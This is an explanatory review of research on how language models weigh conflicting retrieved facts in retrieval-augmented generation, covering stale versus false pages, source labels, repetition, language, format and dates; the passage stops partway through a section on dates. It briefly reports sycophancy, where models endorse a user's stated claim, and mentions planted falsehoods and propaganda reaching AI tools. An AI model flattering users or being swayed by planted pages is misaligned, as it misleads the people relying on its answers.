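# How language models choose between conflicting retrieved facts, and how outdated context leads to confident errors

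## What it means for retrieved facts to conflict

A large language model learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Its training ends on some date, but prices, laws, office-holders and software keep changing, so developers let models retrieve text from a search engine, a company's documents or a file of saved notes. The model then answers with that text in its input. Often the retrieved text is inconsistent. For example, one page gives a shop's refund period as 30 days and another gives 14. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

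### How a passage reaches the model

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which answers a question by first fetching documents and placing them in the model's input. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A small neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar topics. A second network did the same with the question, and the system fetched the passages whose vectors matched it best, five or ten during training. BART, a text-generating model, then read the question together with a passage and wrote the answer.

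In one of their two versions, the arithmetic of the last step is easy to follow. The retriever gives each passage *z* a weight proportional to exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)), where **d**(*z*) is the passage's vector and **q**(*x*) the question's. The probability of an answer *y* is then a weighted sum over the fetched passages:

p(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ p(*z* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *z*)

An engineer can therefore read off each passage's share in the answer as a number. It reflects how well the passage matches the question, and the formula has no term for the passage's age or accuracy. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) treats a different pipeline as standard. That pipeline joins all the retrieved documents into one input and has no such number at the answering stage, so any weighing of one document against another happens inside the network.

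A model's context is everything it reads when it answers: instructions, user messages, retrieved passages, tool output and stored notes. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without any document. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues found their system using both sources within a single sentence. When it wrote about Hemingway, the retrieved documents mattered for the first word of each book title and much less for the rest, and the language model BART could complete "The Sun" to "The Sun Also Rises" without any documents. On one set of questions, the system also gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it.

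Replacing the document collection updates the context but not the model's parameters. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), therefore describes conflicts as inevitable in RAG.

### Where the contradiction sits

Xu and colleagues sort conflicts by the location of the two contradictory statements. In a context-knowledge conflict, the context contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. For instance, a model may have learned the name of one prime minister and then read a news article about the successor. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, gives updated information as a prevalent cause. Xu and colleagues add a second cause, false information planted in the documents or the conversation. The context is right when the world has changed, but the parametric knowledge is right when the context contains a planted falsehood, so a model should neither always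 trust the documents nor always distrust them. Xu and colleagues complain that existing remedies have opposite aims because their designers did not distinguish between the two causes.

Whether a retrieved article conflicts with what a model learned in training depends on the model. An article that contradicts one model may agree with another that finished training a year later, so experimenters have to choose their questions based on what each model has learned.

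A between-passage conflict is a contradiction between two statements in the context, and it can arise even when the model has no parametric knowledge of the subject. The refund pages are an example, since few models will have learned one shop's policy. The same kind of conflict can involve the notes of an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines clashes between an agent's stored notes and its written procedures, and classes them as a special form of between-passage conflict. The word "memory" can be confusing here, because in the literature's term "context-memory conflict" it refers to the parameters, while an agent's "memory" is usually text that the agent saves and later reads back, which makes it context.

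Parametric knowledge can also contradict itself, so that a model gives different answers when the same question is reworded. Xu and colleagues trace this to inconsistent training text, randomness in how models pick words, and attempts to edit single facts in the parameters. In one test they report, GPT-4 had an inconsistency rate of 13% on reworded commonsense questions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of this kind of conflict.

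### Four cases that look alike

What the model should answer depends on why the statements differ, not on where the contradiction is. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a test set around this idea in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. It has 458 questions, with about nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled the reason for any disagreement among the results and settled their own differences by discussion, then a third annotator reviewed the labels. Each label comes with a description of how a person would normally respond.

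A stale statement was once correct but became wrong when the facts changed, and the page still presents it as current. Search results for how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when each page appeared. A good answer gives the up-to-date figure. Cattan and colleagues also allow it to mention that older pages differ, but don't require this. A statement isn't stale just because it is old. An old page that says the Titanic left Southampton on 10 April 1912 is still correct.

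A false statement, unlike an outdated one, was never correct. For a question about when season 5 of the series *Prison Break* came out, one page gave 4 April 2017 for the premiere and 30 May for the last episode, while another gave 30 May as the release date. A good answer here relies on the first page and ignores the second. Preferring the newest page would not reliably prevent the mistake, because the false page may be the newer one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava distinguished out-of-date data from erroneous data in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, a database paper that predates language models, and noted that frequent updating can introduce errors.

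A disputed question may have no single right answer. Small studies of intermittent fasting in people with diabetes have found weight loss and a lower need for insulin, while other pages advise diabetics against it. In such cases, Cattan and colleagues want a neutral account of the disagreement. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) assembled 107 contentious issues in *MILLSTONE*, many of which have no objectively correct answer and so can't be settled by choosing the newest page or the view that appears on the most pages.

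Retrieved facts can also seem to conflict when they are true statements about different things with the same name. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) asked models for George Washington's occupation and supplied extracts on the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. All the extracts are correct, and a good answer covers all three men and cites the source for each. Models of that time often failed to do this. Qwen1.5 72B answered 95.9% of the questions correctly when it saw one person's extract at a time, but only 28.2% when it saw all of them together and had to list every answer. In many of its failures, it picked one person and ignored the rest. GPT-3.5 tended to ask which person the user meant, which Pham and colleagues considered safe but not very helpful, since the user would have to read all the extracts to reply.

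Short extracts make these cases harder to tell apart. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues got search snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seemed to contradict each other. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events in the company's history, and the team replaced the snippets with longer passages. A system that splits documents into 100-word pieces can easily cut out the sentence that explains the difference.

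A set of retrieved documents can also contain more than one kind of conflict. Wang and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth, with documents for 1963 (the basketball player), 1956 (a professor) and 1998 (a falsehood they planted). The right response reports 1963 and 1956, says which man each year belongs to, and leaves out 1998. A system designed to find the one correct value will omit the professor, while reporting every value would include the falsehood. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of documents supporting each valid answer from one to three, so that a model could not succeed by choosing the most frequent answer.

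In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in a larger set of 5,781 items. They mark the model right or wrong when statements differ because of time, misinformation or a faulty step of reasoning. When the difference comes from perspective, ambiguous names or level of detail, they measure how evenly the model's summary uses the evidence. This division seems sensible. Pham and colleagues recommend more generally that models report conflicts and leave the decision to the user, which is right for the three George Washingtons. However, a customer who asks about refunds wants to know which period applies today, and a list of both periods doesn't tell them.

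It is unclear how common each case is in ordinary searches. Of the 458 questions in Cattan and colleagues' set, 62 involved outdated information and only five involved misinformation. They warn that these proportions depend on which questions they chose, and suggest that search engines are keeping misleading pages out of the top results. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same set and had to add false statements because it contained too few. Much of the evidence on how models treat falsehoods therefore comes from text that researchers altered, whereas outdated statements are easy to find in real search results.

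### A yardstick for weighing pages

For stale and false statements, where only one value can be right, elementary probability offers a standard of comparison. It is an illustration of how evidence ought to add up, and not an account of what a language model computes:

odds after reading = odds before reading × the weight of each independent piece of evidence

The weight is the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if one value were current to how likely it would be if the other were. For example, a page with "14 days" on it and a weight of 4 to 1 is four times as likely to turn up if the period is 14 days as if it is 30.

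Suppose three pages that are copies of one text give the refund period as 30 days, and one newer page gives 14 days. Suppose also that the two values are equally likely before any page is read, and that each independent page favors its value by 4 to 1. Counting the copies separately gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 for 30 days, which the newer page reduces to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94% for the stale value. But two of the three copies add no evidence, because they would carry the same figure whether or not it was still correct. Counted as one source, the copies give 4 to 1 for 30 days, and the newer page's 4 to 1 for 14 days makes the odds even again.

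A date showing that the new page replaced the old one breaks the tie. If the date favors 14 days by 9 to 1, in addition to the evidence from the page's statement itself, the odds for 14 days become 9 to 1, or 90%. A reader who still counts the copies separately has odds of 16 to 1 for the stale value before considering the date, and the date only reduces them to 16 to 9, or nearly 2 to 1.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a similar example, in which five databases list the employers of five researchers. Only one database is right about all five. Two others copied from a third and added some errors of their own. A simple majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers. Ignoring the two databases that copied leaves only one wrong, and giving more weight to the more accurate databases corrects that one.

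Sources rarely disclose that they copied, so Dong and colleagues looked for shared mistakes. If independent sources err 20% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong values, two sources will agree on the right value with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on the same wrong value with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.004. A run of identical errors is therefore a strong sign of copying. The reasoning is weaker for stale facts, and Dong and colleagues confined this method to information that seldom changes. Two careful websites that each recorded last year's refund policy will share the old figure even if neither copied the other, so their agreement is poor evidence of the current policy, though it is good evidence of last year's.

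Parametric knowledge affects the calculation by setting the model's odds before it reads the retrieved text. If a model had learned the 30-day figure and started at 5 to 1 in its favour, the same evidence, correctly counted, would bring the odds to 9 to 5 for 14 days. Those starting odds are doubtful if the model learned the figure from earlier copies of the same old page, since the page would then count twice. They also depend in part on how often the figure appeared in the training text, which doesn't show whether it is still correct.

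The user's own words can also influence the answer. Triedman and Shmatikov define sycophancy as a model's tendency to agree with the stance in the prompt. On questions of fact, this means that the model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject, because the user appears to believe it. A customer who writes "I have 30 days, don't I?" adds almost no evidence about the policy, unless they know it from another source. A confident error is a wrong answer that gives no sign of doubt or of the conflicting evidence, such as a flat assurance of 30 days from a model that had the newer page in its context.

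## Experiments on source, repetition, language and format

An experimenter can find out what sways a model by giving it two contradictory statements, recording its answer, then changing one detail and asking again. If the answers consistently differ, that detail affected the model's choice. Whether it should have depends on the detail. The odds calculation above shows that a source's name can be a good reason to favor a statement, but a second copy of the same sentence is not, and the layout of a page rarely is.

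### The source of a statement

Chiang and Lee (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*. They used 125 yes/no questions about things that don't exist, so no model could know the answers from training. One question was whether the "PantheraX genome project" had edited leopards' genes to prevent a disease. For each question, GPT-4 wrote one page supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". Chiang and Lee labelled one page as coming from Wikipedia and the other as coming from WordPress, which mostly hosts personal blogs, then swapped the labels.

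Swapping the web addresses made little difference. When GPT-4-turbo had to reply with one word, it answered "no" to 83.2% of the questions if the "no" page had a Wikipedia address, and to 74.4% if it had a WordPress address. For most of the other seven models, the answers changed less than that, and for none did they change significantly when the models could explain their answers. Most of the models still mentioned the sources in their explanations, and when Chiang and Lee asked directly which website was more trustworthy, the models chose Wikipedia. Swapping the publication dates had a much larger effect, which the next section covers.

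Two years later, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that the source clearly affects which fact a model chooses. They tested 13 open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters on 7,440 conflicts about invented entities, such as people, buildings and companies. Each conflict consisted of two tables about the same entity that differed in a single value, such as a date of birth. The researchers presented the tables first without a source and then with invented sources of four types: a government office, a newspaper, a private person or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to pick answer A or B, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each letter, with the tables in both orders.

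They define a source preference as a difference between two probabilities:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

For example, a model that gives A a probability of 50% without sources and 65% with them has a preference of 15 percentage points for A's source over B's. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any leaning the model already had towards one of the two values.

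Every model favoured a table with a source over a table marked "No source available". Across the 13 models, government offices ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect. The models' stated opinions again did not always match their answers. When asked which of two sources was more credible, with no conflict to resolve, the models reversed their earlier preference in 38 of 195 comparisons.

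Newer models may have learned to use source labels, but other differences between the two experiments could also explain the results. Schuster and colleagues could detect small shifts in probability over thousands of conflicts, whereas Chiang and Lee counted changed answers to 125 questions. A bare table also gives a model little information besides the source, while a full web page contains arguments. And a civil registry and an anonymous account differ more in credibility than Wikipedia and WordPress do. Running the 2026 test on the 2024 models would help separate these explanations.

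A careful reader would also consider the source, since a civil registry has birth records and a stranger on social media usually doesn't. But the right ranking of sources depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a more credible source on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They therefore don't propose their ranking as a standard for models. The type of source may not help with a stale fact, because a government office can also forget to update its website.

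### Repetition against the source

Earlier work had suggested that models follow the majority, a finding that Schuster and colleagues credit to Xie et al. (2024) and Jin et al. (2024). But the majority claim in a set of documents usually appears several times, so a model that follows it may be responding to the number of sources or only to the repeated words.

Schuster and colleagues separated the two with three arrangements. In each one, a government office gives one value and social media gives the other.

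- Two different users each post the same table, so the model reads the value twice from two sources.
- One table names both users in its heading, so the model reads the value once from two sources.
- One user's table appears twice, so the model reads the value twice from a single source.

With two users and two tables, all the models switched to the social media value, and the average preference shifted by 33.9 points. The duplicate table from a single user shifted it nearly as much, by 30.0 points. When two users shared one table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government value.

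By the standard from the previous section, models should give weight to a second independent user but not to a duplicate table. Yet the duplicate shifted the models' preferences almost five times as much as the second user did. Most models even preferred a repeated table of unknown origin to a single table from a named source.

The researchers then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better: they trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as it had originally given when the table appeared once. The training examples featured newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government offices and social media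 accounts. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to about 9.6 in conflicts between a government source and no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

This remedy has been shown to work only on one small model and one artificial task. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting the duplicate tables would also have solved the problem. Deleting duplicates is harder in a real collection, where copies have different wording and may include corrections. The models also had to pick one of two letters without reasoning first. In a further test they could choose "Can't be answered", the sensible reply because nothing in the tables settled the question. When the tables had no sources, Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, but OLMo-2-32B gave it 0.2%, and most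 models were closer to OLMo's figure. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

### Rewording a single document

Copies on the web are rarely identical. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested reworded copies with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 yes/no questions and 15,058 documents found through Google. GPT-4o wrote the questions about contested topics, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question has about nine documents, split almost evenly between the two answers. Naphade cut each document down to its most relevant paragraph and left out its web address and date.

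For the repetition test, each model first answered without documents. Naphade then supplied only documents that contradicted this answer and counted how many were needed to change it. The documents were different web pages in one condition and paraphrases of a single page in the other. The results are averages over 200 questions.

| Model | Answer changed by different documents | Answer changed by paraphrases of one document | Documents needed for a change (different / paraphrased) |
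|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 / 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 / 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 / 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 / 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often in response to paraphrases than to different pages, though they needed more paraphrases. With only one or two documents, different pages changed Llama-3.1-70B's answers more often, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of documents grew. Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the runs of paraphrases were longer, since the average question has fewer than five documents on each side, while a paraphrasing model can produce any number of versions.

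The effect is also weaker when the model sees both sides. In another test, Naphade started with one document for each answer and then added more on one side. The models changed their answers less often, and Llama-3.1-70B now responded more to different documents than to paraphrases. In some of these tests, paraphrases still had the stronger effect on the smaller models. This test is closer to a conflict between passages than the first one, where the documents all agreed and contradicted only the model's initial answer.

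Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models. The exception is Gemini-2.5-FL, a commercial model from Google, which had the largest gap between paraphrases and different documents, at 11.9 points. However, Naphade queried the model directly, and a finished search product may filter out duplicates before passing results to the model. Schuster and colleagues also mention a 2024 NewsGuard report that propaganda from a Moscow-based network had entered Western AI tools. This makes the risk plausible but doesn't show that repetition was the cause, since the same material could have reached the models through their training text.

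Naphade also tested order and found a small effect. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting that answer came first. A careful reader would give no weight to position in a shuffled list, although a high rank in real search results may indicate relevance. A later section covers the internal causes of such order effects.

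Larger models moved less from their initial answers. Across ten Llama and Qwen models, Naphade fitted a curve for the average shift in the probability of "yes" after reading:

shift = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

This gives 0.18 for a model with one billion parameters and about 0.12 for one with 70 billion, a drop of a third, with wide variation between models. Naphade also reports a far smaller shift of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is hard to reconcile with the curve. That figure is close to the change in the model's average probability of "yes" after reading, from 0.681 to 0.688, in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. The same model changed its answer to 12.1% of the questions, so it was less rigid than a shift of 0.0074 would imply. Rigidity is sometimes desirable. One of Naphade's example questions is whether vaccines cause autism, and a model should keep its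 answer to that however many pages contradict it. But rigidity would be harmful if the model's initial answer were out of date.

Asking a model which document influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. For 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would change its answer the most, then removed each document in turn and measured the change. The model named the right document 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents. Some of the errors may have occurred because several documents had almost the same influence. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the probabilities, but this is a weak test of whether reasoning helps because the request came after the model had given its first answer.

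### The language of a passage

In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested whether the language of a statement also affects which of two conflicting facts a model chooses. They inserted two contradictory sentences, each in a different language, at different places in a collection of real news articles. For example, an English sentence names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of the invented band Cinderfax, and a Chinese sentence names John Ashwren. A second version of the collection swaps the languages. If the model answers "Delcroft" in one version and "Ashwren" in the other, it has followed the language rather than the name or its position. The experiment covered 12 models and five languages (Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish), with collections of about 1,000 to 25,000 words.

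All the models tended to pass over statements in Russian. In the longest collections, the estimated odds of a model choosing English over Russian, when language determined the choice, were between about 7 to 1 and 38 to 1. Chinese had an advantage in these collections, and models from China and Western countries showed broadly similar patterns. The models had no corresponding trouble finding answers in collections entirely in Russian, so difficulty reading Russian doesn't explain the result.

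Östling and Kurfalı's design suggests that language played a much larger role than they report. They write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but they compare their counts with a maximum of 1,200, when each language combination has only 120 comparisons (24 pairs of collections, with questions in five languages). The 24 comes from dividing 240 pairs over ten combinations. GPT-5-mini chose the English statement over the Russian one in both versions 93 times out of 120, and the Russian one over the English 4 times, so its answer followed the language in about four out of five cases for this combination.

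The language of the question also affected which statement a model chose. When language decided the outcome, Command R7B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, chose the Russian statement every time if the question was in Russian and 2% of the time if it was in English. Two people asking the same question about the same documents in different languages could therefore get different answers. The articles were translations of the same English-language news, so their language gave no indication of which statement was right. A careful reader might trust a local-language newspaper more on local affairs, but because of its source rather than its language.

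The models almost never mentioned the second answer. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 trials with short collections and 13 of 2,400 with long ones, and no model did so in more than 1% of trials. This was partly because the instructions asked for only the full name. When Östling and Kurfalı removed that sentence, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 short trials, or 37%. Most answers still gave one name, even though the short collections were only about 1,000 words long. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning effort and caution that the results may not hold at higher settings.

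### Format and appearance

Retrieved facts also arrive in different formats, because companies keep some information in prose and some in databases. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 12,000 pairs of contradictory claims with supporting text. They had GPT-4o-mini convert some of the texts into a table, an infobox (the summary panel at the side of a Wikipedia article) or a knowledge graph (a list of facts in the form "subject, relation, object"). They tested ten models, including GPT-4o-mini and four versions of Qwen3. To keep parametric knowledge out of the result, they asked each model every question 16 times without documents and dropped the question if the model ever produced the true claim.

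Models preferred plain text to structured formats. When the two sides contained nearly the same facts and the model chose only one of them, it chose the table over the text 39.8% of the time, the knowledge graph 33.6% and the infobox 23.5%. Tables did worse than knowledge graphs in the first round of tests, where the conversions could contain different amounts of detail, so the ranking among structured formats isn't very stable. Models chose a structured source more often when it had more rows or entries. They chose the competing text more often when the structured source's brackets, colons and separators were replaced at random, even though its facts were left intact.

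Mixed formats also made models less likely to acknowledge both conflicting claims. They did so in 3% to 24% of answers when the formats differed, and in 28% to 53% when the formats matched, as with two tables or two knowledge graphs. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest repairing broken markup and converting everything to one format before the model reads it. This seems sensible for a shop that keeps its current refund period in a table and still has the old one in a blog post. The conflicts were artificial, and GPT-4o-mini both converted the texts and judged the answers, although people who checked a sample agreed with 99.8% of its judgements.

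A page's visual design can affect a model's answer when the model reads screenshots. Chiang and Lee showed models two pages that contradicted each other, one plain and one styled. Claude 3 Haiku answered "no" to 79.2% of questions when the "no" page was the styled one, and to 10.4% when it was the plain one. In the explanations they examined, Haiku never mentioned the design. It misread the plain page or attributed the styled page's sentences to it. The effect shrank when the model also received the pages' text, and GPT-4o did not show it.

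Format can occasionally be evidence of a page's reliability. Broken markup may mean that a program extracted the page badly and lost part of it, and a detailed record may come from someone with better access to the facts. But a false page can also be well formatted and detailed, and anyone who wants to influence a model can easily produce one.

### From constructed conflicts to real document collections

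These experiments can isolate a cue because they remove everything else a reader would normally use. Schuster and colleagues made both values equally plausible, so their results measure what influences a model's choice, not how often it chooses wrongly. In an actual search, one claim is often less believable from the start, and a cue that decides between equally plausible claims may have no effect there.

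Retrieved pages also differ in many features at once. A government page may be the most widely copied page on a subject and also be in the language of the question, and a social media post might be the only source with a table. Chiang and Lee changed one feature at a time, which they list as a limitation. Schuster and colleagues did combine source and repetition, and repetition reversed the ranking of sources they had measured without it. Adding up the separate effects is therefore an unsafe way to predict how a model will treat a given set of pages.

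The experimenters also made sure that both claims reached the model. A real system might retrieve five copies of the false claim and miss the true one, and then even a model that weighed its evidence perfectly would give the wrong answer. How often this happens depends on the search engine and the document collection, which these experiments did not examine.

The main limitation of these experiments for understanding outdated information is that invented facts have no history. Cinderfax never changed its singer, and neither name was ever correct. In a real collection, an old figure has usually had more time to spread than its replacement, and other sites may keep repeating it after the original page has changed. If models respond to repetition there as they do in these experiments, they will tend to favour the outdated value, and the date will be the most useful cue against it.

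## Experiments on dates and versions

A date helps only if the system passes it to the model with the text and the model uses it as evidence of which statement is current. Before that, the search step determines which versions the model receives.

### Why a search returns old and new text together

Similarity search usually scores a passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector **p** and the question's vector **q**:

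similarity = (**q** · **p**) ÷ (|**q**| × |**p**|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Because "Refunds are available for 30 days" and "Refunds are available for 14 days" share almost every word, their vectors are close together. Both score about equally well for a question about refunds, so a search that finds one will normally find the other.

A system could try to solve this earlier by comparing each new sentence with the stored ones and replacing any it contradicts. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) tested whether similarity scores could support such a rule, using 98 labelled pairs of statements. The 22 contradictions had an average similarity of 0.812, slightly above the 0.800 of the 32 duplicates, which restated the same fact. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080, for example, alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

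A difference of 0.012 means little in groups this small, especially as the scores in both ranged from about 0.5 to 1. The overlap between the two groups is the more secure finding. Even at a similarity of 0.98, the most precise cut-off Yadav found, five of the 15 pairs above it were not duplicates, and a system that discarded them as repeats would have lost new information.

Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, which is the probability that a random pair from one group scores higher than a random pair from another, so 0.5 would be chance. According to the abstract, the figure measures how well contradictions are separated from duplicates, but the results section says it compares duplicates with all other pairs. The second description fits the averages better, because the other pairs include 22 new facts that are easy to tell from duplicates, with an average similarity of only 0.477. If so,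 the figure for contradictions and duplicates alone is probably closer to chance. Yadav tested only one embedding model and sells MemStrata, a product based on a different method, so an independent replication would be useful.

Naming the version in the question doesn't reliably help the search either. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) give the example of a question about whether a function is stable in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. A standard search returned passages from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2, and the function's status had changed between them. On 20 questions of this kind, standard RAG was right 55% of the time. Huwiler and colleagues also cite HoH, a 2025 benchmark of outdated information in retrieval, as confirmation that standard RAG fails on such material.

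### What models answer when both versions arrive

Yadav tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 90 pairs of sentences that differed in only one value, such as a session timeout of 1,800 or 3,600 seconds. The model was asked for the current value. When it could decline to answer, it gave the old value 5% to 30% of the time, depending on the type of fact. When it had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time. The lowest figure was for software versions, where the higher number is usually the newer one.

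Yadav presents these errors as a structural failure of RAG. They are also what one would expect from a model that couldn't tell which sentences were newer. The sentences had no dates and the search did not preserve their order of arrival, so declining was the right response. In an earlier version of the test, the old sentences were labeled "[OUTDATED]", and removing the label lowered one RAG system's accuracy by 14 percentage points. Models can therefore use an explicit label, but real documents seldom have one.

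Real pages contain more clues and more old values. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, collected old copies of Wikipedia pages for a benchmark called Temporal Wiki, with questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. They gave the models either a copy from soon after the year in question or the latest copy, which also covers later events. They removed tables and lists, so the models had to find the answer in prose.

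Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of the questions correctly without any document. When it read the whole page from soon after the year in question, it got 17% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, and with the latest page it got 24% of them wrong. Some of these losses may be lucky guesses that did not repeat. The earlier page also corrected 65% of the model's original mistakes, and the latest page corrected 62%. Overall, reading the earlier page raised accuracy from 62% to about 76%, and fetching only the 12 most relevant extracts from that page raised it to about 87%. The latest page did worse in every comparison, which suggests that the newest text isn't the best source for a question about the past.

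Their second benchmark, Unified Clark, joins all the news articles about a person or organisation into one dated document. The model has to list every value a fact has had, such as all of LeBron James's teams, so the benchmark tests completeness as well as conflict. GPT-4o mini scored 47% with the full text and 48% with retrieved extracts.

Finding the last version of a fact is difficult when the context contains many versions. *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models* (Qiao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists that repeat the same cue with a new value each time, and asked for the first and last values. In the artificial lists, the cues and values were random English words and the number of versions ranged from 32 to 512. Accuracy on the first value stayed high, while accuracy on the last value fell as the lists grew. The gap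 widened quickly up to 128 versions, then levelled off for many models. It soon exceeded 60 points for small and medium-sized Llama and Qwen models, but was much smaller for Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same pattern appeared in 164 real sequences, such as the presidents of Italy, averaging about nine versions each. Llama 3.1 8B found the first value in 96.3% of them and the last in 75.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 99.4% and 88.4%. The gap remained when Qiao and colleagues had a model rewrite the sequences as stories.

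These lists had no dates, and the instructions defined the latest value as the last one in the list. The models only had to find the end of the list, not judge which value was valid, yet the smaller ones often failed. Including two worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the last value to 84.8%, and so did asking it to treat the entries as a chain of updates. Asking it to mark the earlier values as obsolete hardly helped, with accuracy at 76.8%. A later section covers the internal signals behind these errors, as well as updates in conversations and agent logs.

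### Whether the fact is likely to have changed

A surprising report about a baseball player's team is more plausible than one about his birthplace, because players change teams but not birthplaces. Two earlier benchmarks disagreed on whether models are easier to correct on changeable facts. MULAN found that they are, and DynamicQA found the opposite. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applied each study's methods to the other's questions. MULAN's finding held under both methods, while the results on DynamicQA's questions were mixed. DynamicQA had identified changeable facts by counting Wikipedia edits, so some of the facts it classed as changeable were stable, such as who directed a film.

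This suggests that models are somewhat sensitive to whether a fact can change. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) examined whether models use this sensitivity to decide between a document and their parametric knowledge. The test set contains 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and a similar number of stable ones. Each model read one short passage and had to evaluate it critically before answering. The two informative cases are a true passage about a changed fact, which the model should accept, and a false passage about a stable fact, which it should reject.

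Most of the models accepted both the new answers for changed facts and the false answers for stable ones. Qwen-3-8B gave the new answer for 80.5% of the changed facts and the false answer for 87.2% of the stable ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 63.7% and 57.8%. Ignorance of the stable facts explains little of the false answers, because Wallat and colleagues found that models accepted the passages at similar rates whether or not they could answer the question without one.

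In 1,000 cases with a false passage about a stable fact, GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning discussed whether the fact could change in 79.0%, but used this to resolve the conflict in only 3.5%. The reasoning of the smaller Qwen-3-8B mentioned a conflict in just 16.8% of the cases, although the model had learned the right answer to half of the questions.

Wallat and colleagues then told the models the current date and the date their training data ended, and asked them to consider whether the answer would change over time. Accuracy on changed facts rose by 20 points for GPT-OSS-20B, from 51.5% to 71.6%, and by 11 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The two dates alone produced more than half of each gain. The gains for the other four reasoning models were small and inconsistent, which is how Wallat and colleagues describe the results overall. The two GPT-OSS models thus accepted new information more readily,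 but they became no better at rejecting false passages about stable facts.

Each test included only one passage, so the models never had to choose between two documents. The results still matter for that choice, because a date is strong evidence for who currently holds an office but very weak evidence for where someone was born. A model that doesn't account for this difference can't weigh dates correctly.

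### Dates as evidence and dates as a surface signal

In Chiang and Lee's experiment, described earlier, swapping two pages' publication dates changed models' answers far more than swapping their web addresses. Models may take a date as evidence that a statement is still valid, or they may favour whichever passage has a date that looks right, whatever the date refers to. Two later experiments help distinguish these explanations.

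In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied reranking, in which a language model reorders search results by relevance before another model or a person reads them. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, first ranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage. The top passage was dated 1 January 1926, the next one 1927, and so on to 2025 for the last. Each model then ranked the passages again.

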